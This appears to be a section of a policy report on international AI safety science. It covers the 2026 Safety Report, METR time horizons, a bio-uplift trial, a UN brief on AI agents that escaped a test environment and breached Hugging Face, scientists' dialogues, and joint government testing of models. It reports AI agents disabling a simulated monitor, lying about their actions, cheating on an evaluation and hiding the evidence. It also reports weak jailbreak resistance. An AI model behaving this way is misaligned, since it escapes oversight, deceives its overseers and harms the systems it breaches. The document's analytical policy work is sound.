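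But early restrictions on biological AI would also do harm. According to Bengio and colleagues, one survey of 375 specialised AI tools for biology found that only 3% had any safeguards. Scientists use many of the same tools to develop medicines, though, and a broad restriction would slow that work too.

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took the cautious side of the dilemma. They released new models with extra safeguards against biological misuse, although none had shown that its model would give a novice meaningful help in making a weapon. OpenAI called this a "precautionary approach". In effect, the companies acted because they could not rule out the danger. This was fairly easy for them, because each was adding filters to its own product. A government that wanted to ban a product or close a field of research would need more evidence, because the decision would burden others,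 who might have trouble reversing it.

The opposite worry is that the reports give speculative risks too much weight. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, want governments to be wary of drastic measures against speculative dangers. Tucker and colleagues made a related complaint about the UN panel's July report.

The 2026 Safety Report gives these critics some evidence. Its section on loss of control runs to eight pages, the longest of the eight sections on individual risks, even though Bengio and colleagues believed that systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause it. The section on job losses has five pages. This is partly because the writers deliberately concentrated on areas where scientific understanding is thinnest. They also call the loss-of-control scenarios "hypothesised" and explain what existing systems could not yet do. Still, a minister who judged the importance of each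 risk by the length of its section would be misled.

Some of the experiments in that section are also weaker evidence than they sound. In one, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models then disabled a simulated monitoring system and gave false accounts of what they had done. This shows the models could do such things, but not how often they would in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues also note that behaviour in experiments may not carry over to real deployment.

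In reply to the sceptics, Bengio told Transformer that several concerns "were only theoretical until this year", but that some leading models had since shown early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of their situation. A risk that is speculative in one edition can therefore be measurable in the next. Casper's argument seems strongest for rules that produce such measurements, because a mistaken reporting requirement does much less harm than a mistaken ban.

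### The half-hour figure

According to the February 2026 report, AI agents can "reliably complete some tasks" that take a programmer about half an hour. A year earlier, the figure was under ten minutes.

The estimate came from METR, whose researchers time skilled people on software tasks and then work out how long a task can be before an AI agent's success rate falls below a chosen level. When that level is 80%, they call the result the 80% time horizon. "Reliably" in the report therefore means succeeding about four times in five, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many professional settings would probably require a higher success rate.

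In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that METR's 80% time horizon had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by May. METR also publishes a much longer 50% time horizon, so comparisons over time need to use the same success rate. For the best systems in the February report, the 50% horizon was just over two hours and the 80% horizon was 25 to 30 minutes. Comparing that 80% horizon with a later 50% horizon would greatly exaggerate the progress.

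Both figures are METR's 80% horizon for software tasks, so they are comparable, though not perfectly. METR introduced a revised set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and in March it corrected its calculations, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. These changes are unlikely to explain a sixfold increase.

The report's projection was also too slow. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months, and they expected AI to manage tasks lasting several hours by 2027 if the trend continued. At that rate, the roughly 2.6 doublings from 30 minutes to 186 would have taken about 18 months, but they took well under a year.

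An error of a few months now can grow to years later on. If agents could complete half-hour tasks in late 2025 and that length doubles every seven months, they would reach month-long tasks (160 hours of work) around the autumn of 2030, roughly as in the OECD's third scenario. Starting from the May 2026 figure, they would get there about a year earlier. The UN panel's July report gives a doubling time of four to seven months, and at four months that date would move up to the spring of 2028. These dates only extend a trend, and trends like this can break.

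The newer figure also undermines part of the loss of control section. Bengio and colleagues wrote there that long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible", partly because agents failed at longer tasks. Three hours is still far from the sustained operation they had in mind, but their assessment is less reassuring now. Their more general findings, that agents were improving quickly and that nobody could predict the pace, have held up. So has their warning that METR's tasks leave out many of the complications of real work, such as incomplete information and coordination with others.

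### The laboratory trial

About two weeks after the February 2026 report came out, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. Some could use AI, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

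The trial weakens one statement in the report. Bengio and colleagues had written that controlled studies and new benchmarks "suggest" that AI can help with weapons development substantially more than the internet alone can. Hong and colleagues found no such advantage when novices had to do the physical work themselves. Their result supports the experts who told Bengio and colleagues that equipment, materials and practical skill remain serious obstacles. It is also a reason to be careful with results like o3's in virology, since a model can give excellent advice that a beginner can't carry out.

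But too few people finished for the trial to settle the matter. If the groups were about the same size, these percentages mean four people finished with AI and five without it. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points lower with AI to six points higher, so the results are compatible with AI making no difference or with it almost doubling the completion rate. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which were no longer the best available when the trial appeared.

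The trial doesn't contradict Anthropic's study either, because the two measured different things. AI may help a novice more with obtaining materials or drawing up a plan than with growing cells. The trial also doesn't show that the companies were wrong to add safeguards. They had said only that they could not rule out meaningful help to novices, and these figures don't rule it out.

The report's overall judgement that the evidence "is mixed" therefore still held after the trial, but its half-hour figure was out of date by the end of spring. The judgement held partly because "mixed" is so vague. An official can do more with a precise figure, but needs to know when it was measured and how fast it is changing.

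### The key updates of October and November 2025

The Safety Report falls behind new evidence more because of its yearly schedule than because of slow production. Bengio and colleagues stopped taking in new evidence only about two months before publication, but each edition remains current for at least twelve months. Its newest evidence may therefore be fourteen months old before a replacement appears.

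Bengio's team tried to fill this gap in 2025 with two short reports called key updates. The October update covered capabilities and their implications for risk, and the November update covered technical safeguards and risk management. Members of the team argued in an article for Transformer that the field was advancing "far too fast for a single annual report".

The updates came nine and ten months after the January 2025 edition. The first, on capabilities, came out about four months before the next full report, and the second, on safeguards, only two or three months before it. An update in the spring or early summer would have helped readers more, when the January edition was beginning to date and the next one was still far off.

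Dividing the material between two updates meant that an official responsible for safeguards could read one short document instead of hundreds of pages, and the team could publish one part without waiting for the other. The drawback was that it separated capabilities from safeguards, although they affect each other. If models become better at recognising tests, for example, the safeguards that depend on those tests become less trustworthy. The full report can cover both together.

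### The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. It concerns a single event, in which OpenAI's agents left their restricted testing environment and reached the internet before breaching Hugging Face. The breach lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect it for days, according to the OECD incident database entry *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). An AI system wrote the entry's summary.

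According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said that the intruder had obtained several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that the company had found no evidence of changes to its public models.

In a press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave these main findings:

- Three conditions for loss of control had come together outside a laboratory: a goal that conflicted with people's intentions, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.
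- The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and that safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities.
- The graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.
- Stopping this incident did not show that people can reliably control AI agents, particularly more capable ones.
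- A failure in one organisation could spread to others and across borders, so AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.
- Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity offer useful practices, including incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but these may not be enough for more capable agents.

The panel's members also distinguished mistakes from misaligned goals, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. Making a system more competent usually helps if its mistakes come from a lack of knowledge, but may make it more dangerous if it is pursuing the wrong goal, because it gets better at achieving that goal. The members classed this incident as a case of misaligned goals. The agents had tried to cheat on an evaluation and had gone to great lengths to hide the evidence.

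The incident also tests the February 2026 Safety Report, which names much the same three conditions. Bengio and colleagues wrote that models which tried to undermine oversight "typically fail in basic ways or are detected", and that the evidence came from specific laboratory settings. Five months later, agents got into another company's systems before anyone stopped them. The report's conclusion that existing systems could not cause loss of control still stands under its demanding definition of that term, but the observations behind it are now much less reassuring.

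The panel was careful about uncertainty. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. It also distinguished what happened in July from what might happen with more capable agents. But the press release includes the much stronger claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", with no indication of how confident the members were. One incident can show that safeguards failed, but not how often they fail or whether they are getting worse. The panel did consider the incident alongside other research, and Bengio said it was not an isolated observation of misaligned goals.

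In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar disputes the emphasis on goals and considers the breach more of a systems problem than an alignment problem. On this view, the main lesson is about how companies build and watch their testing environments. The security specialist Joshua Saxe told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the breach, although he didn't know the details of OpenAI's arrangements. He also thought the incident would look like an "inflection point in AI safety". In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Samuel Hammond distinguishes an AI that misbehaves, as these agents did, from a truly "rogue AI" that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control.

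The panel's findings are consistent with both explanations. According to Common Dreams, it found failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and the response. Better security would probably have prevented this breach, whatever the agents were trying to do. But if training keeps producing agents that look for ways around restrictions, security staff will have to stop every attempt, because one success is enough to cause a breach.

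Even the agents' goal is not entirely clear. METR published an independent investigation on 26 August and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. That may still have been part of an attempt to cheat. The difference matters for prevention because a developer who thinks the agents were trying to steal the answers might only guard the answers better.

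The panel worked quickly, publishing its brief ten weeks after the breach ended and two months after OpenAI confirmed its role on 21 July, a date given in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. Its members had METR's investigation for less than four weeks before publication. They probably set their deadline to fit the General Assembly, since the brief came out just as world leaders were gathering for it.

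The panel labelled the brief an "advance unedited version". The press release mentions no review by outside scientists, whereas several groups of reviewers comment on drafts of the Safety Report. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that Guterres encouraged experts from AI companies and AI safety institutes to engage further with the brief. He made the appeal on the day of publication, too late for their comments to affect the first version.

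This is a defensible choice for a brief about a recent incident. A fully reviewed account in 2027 would have been little use to a government deciding in September whether to ask its own AI companies about their testing environments. But officials may quote an unedited document as if it had the same standing as a full report. The panel could reduce that risk by inviting outside comments for a fixed period, then publishing a corrected version that lists the changes.

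## What do scientists' meetings add?

Scientists' meetings add recommendations, which the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel aren't supposed to make. The meetings also show what researchers from rival countries are willing to sign together. They produce almost no new evidence, and their influence on governments is hard to prove.

### How a meeting differs from a report

A meeting involves far fewer people than the Safety Report. Between 20 and 33 people signed each of the first three statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the best-known meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists. The signers chose their own topics and did not have to cover all the research.

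This makes meetings fast. Participants in the London dialogue of April 2026 drafted and signed their text in three days, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Participants can also say what they want done. As Chair of the Safety Report, Yoshua Bengio could not tell governments to require tests of dangerous models before release. He signed a statement asking for this in London, about ten weeks after the report came out.

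The drawback is that readers learn little about contrary evidence. The London signatories wrote that, as of mid-2025, AI could assist non-experts "in some steps of laboratory work". If they meant Hong and colleagues' trial, they left out its main result, that AI gave the novices no clear overall advantage.

### The five dialogues

Four computer scientists convened the first dialogue in 2023: Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Russell is at the University of California, Berkeley. Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang, a former president of the internet company Baidu, are professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum supports the series and takes no money from AI companies' laboratories, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI.

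*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, dates the first meeting to 18–20 October 2023. The organisers date it to 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit, probably because they released the statement then.

| Meeting | Date | Who took part | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | 20 signatories, including the four conveners | Coordinated research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks from advanced AI |
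| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | 25 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu | A ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself, seek power, deceive its creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | 33 signatories, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland | Emergency agreements between states, proof of safety from developers, and research into checking such proof |
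| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Participants included Hinton, Yao, Russell and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs | Compulsory safety tests and monitoring, red lines that outsiders can verify, and AI designed to be safe from the start |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Signatories included the four conveners | Joint action against cyberattacks and biological misuse by criminals, terrorists and other private groups |

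At Ditchley, the conveners already wanted developers to demonstrate safety first. If developers can't, Russell said, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." The quotation comes from *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, an announcement by CHAI, the research centre Russell founded.

In Beijing, the participants listed red lines, meaning things that no AI system should be able to do. In Venice, they proposed a way to enforce them, which Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes. Developers would have to show their own governments that a system would not cross the lines, and countries could refuse market access to those who broke global standards. By the Shanghai meeting, the scientists could cite experiments in which models had undermined their developers' safety measures.

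The London statement, published in full by Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, is narrower and more practical. The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability in a model that would trigger tests and a delayed release, under a "legal compact" rather than voluntary promises alone. Trusted defenders would get the model early so they could fix software flaws before attackers found them. On biology, the signatories asked companies to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data of openly released models. They also wanted compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

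The signatories also predicted that, on current trends, private groups with minimal capacity would within a year gain "certain" cyberattack capabilities of the kind only states have had. Anyone can check this in April 2027, although "certain" is vague enough that people could disagree about whether the prediction came true.

In Beijing, scientists wanted to prohibit AI systems that enable cyberattacks. Two years later in London, they assumed such systems existed and asked developers to control who could use them. The new position is realistic, but it also means that, at least for cyberattacks, AI systems had crossed the red line before any government adopted it.

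### How Chinese and Western scientists agree on a text

In Beijing and Venice, the participants spent the first day discussing and preparing a statement, which they presented to policymakers on the second. The organisers' accounts describe this timetable but not how disputes over wording are settled. Since people sign as individuals, someone who dislikes a sentence can presumably get it changed or refuse to sign. With 25 or 30 participants, that should push the text towards what nobody strongly opposes.

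Scientists can reach agreement by leaving out a divisive subject. The London statement concerns attacks by "non-state actors", which excludes governments that use AI to attack each other. Yet in February 2026, Bengio had told Transformer about hackers, allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state, who used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in cyberattacks. Professors at Tsinghua could hardly have signed a text about that case. Criminals and terrorists threaten both countries, so they are much easier to name as a common enemy. It isn't clear whether anyone in London tried to include attacks by states.

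Translation adds another difficulty, because the official Chinese version of the London statement differs from the English in places. In English, states should "commit to prevention efforts", whereas in Chinese they should commit to working together on prevention. The stated stakes are trillions of dollars and millions of lives in English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. These differences look like slips rather than signs of hard bargaining, but somebody should have caught them.

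Because the participants don't speak for governments, they could accept red lines in Beijing without official instructions. A diplomat would have needed instructions, and other countries would have held her government to what she accepted. Officials can also listen without promising anything, and the organisers report that the Chinese officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. Unofficial meetings can also continue when governments have little contact. The US and Chinese governments agreed only in September 2026 to pursue talks that might lead to an alert system for AI incidents, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

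But these meetings are not entirely unofficial. A senior official of Singapore's technology agency signed the Venice statement, Fu Ying spent most of her career in China's foreign ministry, and Tsinghua is a state university. These ties make the meetings less independent, but they also mean that an American official may read a Chinese signature as a hint of what Beijing would tolerate.

### The Singapore Consensus

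The Singapore meetings are larger and focus on research rather than rules. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met there to discuss which problems AI safety researchers should work on. The participants included Chinese academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several government institutes. Song, Xue, Ong and colleagues (2025) published the result on 8 May as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

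A committee of eight prepared a draft from the Safety Report and more than a dozen earlier lists of research priorities. All the participants could comment on it, in writing and in person, and the writers revised it several times. They kept what they considered points of broad agreement. Song and colleagues sorted the research into three areas:

- **Development** is building trustworthy systems. Researchers specify how a system should behave, design it to do so, and verify that it does.
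- **Assessment** is finding out how likely and how severe a system's harms are, through tests, audits and forecasts.
- **Control** is watching a system after deployment and intervening when something goes wrong.

The areas overlap. For example, a filter that a company adds to block questions about biological weapons belongs to development if it counts as part of the system, and to control otherwise.

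Singapore AISI published a second edition in July 2026, after a meeting in May with participants from 13 countries. The new edition adds society's resilience as a fourth area because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. This area includes faster repair of vulnerable software and better reporting of incidents. A new companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs.

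The contributors to the second edition include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and from the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. Two work at a think tank under China's industry ministry, but none lists a US federal agency as an employer. The meeting was therefore more successful at bringing together the two countries' companies than their governments.

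Both editions mainly argue that rivals can share some safety research because they all gain from it. Song and colleagues compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. An accident with one company's system could frighten the public away from everyone's. On this view, a company that shares a method for measuring risk gives up little competitive advantage and protects the whole industry.

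The comparison with aviation is helpful but too favorable to AI. Aviation authorities require manufacturers to report many safety problems, while AI developers face far fewer such duties. A technique that makes an AI model better at following instructions also makes it a better product, whereas better crash data rarely makes an aircraft faster. The writers later became slightly more cautious. In 2025, they described areas of mutual interest as information that developers would benefit from sharing widely. In 2026, they described them as areas where collaboration has "minimal downside risks", which is a weaker reason to collaborate.

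The 2026 edition acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. But it excludes policy research, so it offers little help with incentives, which may be the more urgent problem.

### Which safety research rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined the risks of such sharing more closely. They considered four:

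1. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, since some safety techniques also improve a model's performance.
2. It might help a rival catch up.
3. It might reveal secrets about other technology, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid.
4. It might give a dishonest partner the chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then applied these risks to four areas of research.

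| Area | Example | Main worry | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much compute a developer used to train a model | Inspectors might learn about a data centre's chips and security | Better suited |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country might bend the standard to favour its own companies | Better suited |
| Infrastructure | Shared computing power or software for safety experiments | A partner might use it to build more capable or harmful systems | Harder |
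| Evaluations | Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons | The tests themselves may contain sensitive security information | Harder |

Verification did well because it mostly confirms a claim someone has already made, whereas an evaluation is supposed to discover something new about a model, which may be useful to a rival. The Open Skies Treaty illustrates the difference. It let countries fly over each other's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution, so each side knew in advance roughly what the other would be able to see. To guard against backdoors, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

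Verification still carries risks, because designing a device that reports how a chip is being used may require detailed knowledge of the chip, which both governments would be reluctant to share. Bucknall and colleagues identify where cooperation might be less dangerous, but they did not try to measure its benefits, so they do not show whether it is worthwhile.

The Singapore Consensus cites Bucknall and colleagues in support of areas of mutual interest and includes "risk evaluations" among them, but Bucknall and colleagues put evaluations among the areas where cooperation is harder. Both could be right about different tests. Chinese and American researchers could probably share a test for whether a chatbot flatters its users, but not one that shows which questions about smallpox a model can answer. Some government institutes already test models jointly, but mostly with institutes in friendly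 countries.

The groups of experts behind these two documents overlap. Bengio and Sören Mindermann worked on both, and Saad Siddiqui, one of the paper's two first authors, works for the Safe AI Forum.

### Do governments listen?

Zhang Ya-Qin said in 2024 that many governments, "including China", had used statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety as a credible reference when making policies and regulations. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), a FAR.AI announcement of the dialogues' Venice statement, includes his remark. Zhang knows Chinese officials and may be right, but he helped to found the dialogues, and he didn't name a policy that drew on the statements.

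The other evidence is weaker than it first appears. ITU cited the Ditchley and Beijing statements in its 2025 report, but this shows only that its staff had read them. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings, António Guterres named "red lines" as one of his four priorities at the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026. The Beijing participants had used the phrase two years earlier, but so had other scientists and campaigners, and Guterres may have taken it from any of them. AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the Venice statement as "enacted", although the statement is not binding.

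A convincing case that the meetings influenced policy would need a draft law or an official's account that changed after a meeting in a way the participants had asked for. Such records may exist in Beijing, where the scientists met senior officials privately, but outsiders can't see them. The meetings' effect on other researchers is easier to trace. For example, Bucknall and colleagues cite the Venice dialogue as a reason to consider cooperation on verification.

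### The Pugwash precedent

Supporters of these meetings often point to the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein published a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war in 1955. Two years later, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The meetings continued, and in 1995 the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the physicist Joseph Rotblat, one of their founders.

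Historians mostly credit Pugwash with preparing the ground for arms control, above all for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. In 1962, for example, American and Soviet participants proposed sealed automatic instruments that could detect underground nuclear tests with fewer foreign inspectors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea. It made the technical problem smaller, but he and President Kennedy couldn't agree on how many inspections were still necessary, and the 1963 treaty left underground tests out. The Cuban missile crisis and public fear of radioactive fallout also pushed both leaders towards a treaty, so it is hard to say how much Pugwash contributed.

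In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued that such contacts influenced Soviet policy. In a centralised state, a few well-placed scientists could achieve a lot if they reached the leader. This may be encouraging for the AI dialogues, whose Chinese participants seem to have good access to officials.

The precedent is weaker on the Western side. Many of the physicists had worked on weapons or advised their governments, so they knew the secret technology and the people in charge of it. In AI, much of the equivalent knowledge is inside companies, and only one of the 33 signatories in Venice worked for a leading American developer. Nuclear scientists also had Hiroshima as proof of the danger, while AI scientists are arguing partly about systems that don't exist yet.

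Pugwash has also taken up AI. British Pugwash's *Rome Declaration* calls on nuclear states to allow more time for decisions and to prevent cyber operations against the systems that control nuclear weapons.

### Who doesn't attend

People who travel to a meeting about extreme risks from AI usually think the risks are serious. Eleven of the 20 signatories at Ditchley also signed in both Beijing and Venice. Two of the eleven were the founders of the Safe AI Forum, and four of its people signed in Venice. A joint statement can therefore show that worried scientists in China and the West agree with each other, but it is very little evidence of how seriously scientists in general take the risks.

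Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, is conspicuously absent. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that he did not sign the scientists' October 2026 letter on containing AI systems. He has argued that recent security incidents mainly show engineering failures. Including him in a meeting would make it much harder to agree on a statement, but any statement the participants did agree on would be far more persuasive.

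Pugwash also attracted people who feared nuclear war, and it was useful anyway because its participants disagreed about what to do. The AI dialogues may be useful for the same reason, since people who share a fear can still differ widely over the remedy. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compared proposals to regulate AI models above a certain amount of training compute. The proposed thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The London signatories asked governments and developers to set thresholds for hacking ability but didn't suggest any numbers. Even one agreed number would have been more informative than another statement that the danger is real.

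This problem is smaller at the Singapore meetings, because a researcher can support better tests without believing that AI might escape human control. The 2026 contributors included Sara Hooker, who has written about the limits of compute thresholds.

### Would a bigger conference do better?

Bommasani's proposal to have the NeurIPS conference organise scientific consensus on AI policy partly addresses the selection problem, because the more than 16,000 people who attended in 2024 came for all sorts of research rather than because they shared a worry. He argues that a consensus process must be legitimate, meaning that it includes the relevant scientists and is easy to join, and credible, meaning that outsiders trust it. He thinks NeurIPS is stronger on both than any other AI conference. He considers the government summits too political, and contrasts Kamala Harris's 2023 speech on the "full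 spectrum" of AI risk with J.D. Vance's 2025 announcement that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

Bommasani would borrow from the IPCC climate panel, whose authors meet repeatedly, seek agreement through argument instead of votes, and record what they can't agree on. This would take much longer than three days in London, but readers would learn what the sceptics think. He accepts that NeurIPS depends heavily on money from AI companies, but believes conflict-of-interest rules can manage this.

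His argument has since had a serious setback. Because of US sanctions, NeurIPS refused papers from certain Chinese scholars for its 2026 conference and barred them from reviewing. The China Association for Science and Technology and several Chinese scientific societies then snubbed the event, according to CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance*. Weeks later, 16 Chinese societies started their own initiative on AI governance. Even if the organisers repair the relationship, the episode shows how exposed NeurIPS is to American law. The dialogues can move between countries, and have met twice in China, so they may be able to keep Chinese scientists involved when a much larger conference can't.

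## What do joint tests by government institutes add?

Joint tests show whether institutes in different countries get the same result from the same AI model. A report can rarely show this, because it relies on scores published by others. So far, governments have learned more from these tests about how to test AI than about how dangerous any particular model is.

### One maths test, three scores

In October and November 2024, government institutes in the United States, the UK and Singapore each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly released Meta model, on GSM8K, a standard test of school maths problems. Each institute showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The model got 96.4% of the answers right in the American test and 94.8% in the British one, but only 89.9% in Singapore's.

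According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, staff then exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. They found that the institutes had set different limits on how much the model could write, and that their programs extracted its final answer in different ways. Such differences can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, because a model scores nothing if it runs out of room before stating its answer or states it in a form the program doesn't recognise. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

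The correction, though small in the overall score, cut wrong answers from about one in ten to one in 26. A reviewer with only the original scores might have wondered why American and Singaporean researchers disagreed about the model, when they had only marked its answers differently. The British score stayed about a point and a half below the others, perhaps because the UK institute had used different worked examples.

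The institutes also used SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes up answers. The model scored 73.3 in the UK, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. This time the difference came from the instructions given to the model, not from a mistake. The American staff had spent longer on theirs and asked the model to reason step by step, while the others gave it only basic instructions.

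The American score is therefore closer to what the model can do with expert help, which is what a government worried about skilled attackers needs to know. The British score is closer to what an ordinary user would get, which is probably what a hospital buying a chatbot needs to know. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a February 2026 post from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the institutes now agree evaluators should decide which of the two they want to measure before they start.

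### Ten members and a new name

The three institutes ran this pilot for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the US government launched in San Francisco in November 2024. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the founding meeting had three priorities: testing models, the risks of AI-generated content, and methods for assessing the risks of advanced systems. The US Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) reports that the United States became the network's first chair.

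In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) described the name change as part of a wider trend.

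The members are still Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States, according to the UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

China is not a member. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues described a separate Chinese AI Safety Network, which seemed to have few links to the government and published little about its work. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology started its own international initiative and invited organisations everywhere to pool their tests. If British and Chinese testers got different scores for the same model, they would have no regular way to compare the logs and find out why.

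### From chatbots to agents

The network ran two larger exercises in 2025. Singapore led the first, on languages, with Japan and the UK as co-leads. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gave an early account in February, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, on AI agents.

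| Exercise | Who ran the models | Models | What they tested | Main result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading, and performance in 14 languages | Differences in method moved scores by up to 9 points | International Network of AI Safety Institutes |
| Languages, report of June 2025 | Singapore, with extra runs by Australia and Japan | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English | Vij and colleagues |
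| Agents, fraud and data leaks, July 2025 | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | On average, the agents passed 46% and 23% of the tasks | Seah and colleagues |
| Agents, hacking, July 2025 | UK, EU AI Office, Australia | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking puzzles | Most changes of settings made little difference | Seah and colleagues |

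For the language exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Human markers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the attempts safely. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

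In the agent exercise, the models could use simulated tools, such as email and file search. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file of tweets to post, one of which included a password. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57%.

Not all of the failures behind these low rates were harmful. In the innocent tasks, an agent also failed if it couldn't work the tools, which happened in about 30% of attempts in English. The agent exercise also used different models and tasks from the language exercise, so the drop from 85% to 46% is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

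In the hacking puzzles, agents had to find a hidden string of text by breaking into a practice system. Doubling the amount of text an agent could use, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), led to almost no extra successes. Raising the *temperature*, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's scores and hardly affected the other's. The sensitive model is Model E in the main analysis but Model F in the list of lessons near the end. This is probably a slip, but readers can't easily check because the models are anonymous.

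Some puzzles were also faulty. In one, the instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was actually called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues recommend reading the record of what an agent did before concluding that it lacks a skill.

By November 2026, the network had apparently published no further joint exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports a search that found none. Singapore and South Korea continued the work on data leaks as a pair. For *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), their institutes tested agents on 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival. The network as a whole has concentrated on guidance. At a meeting in Seoul in 2026, it presented its first best-practice document, on how outside evaluators should choose tests,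 make results comparable and keep proper logs.

### When an AI marks the answers

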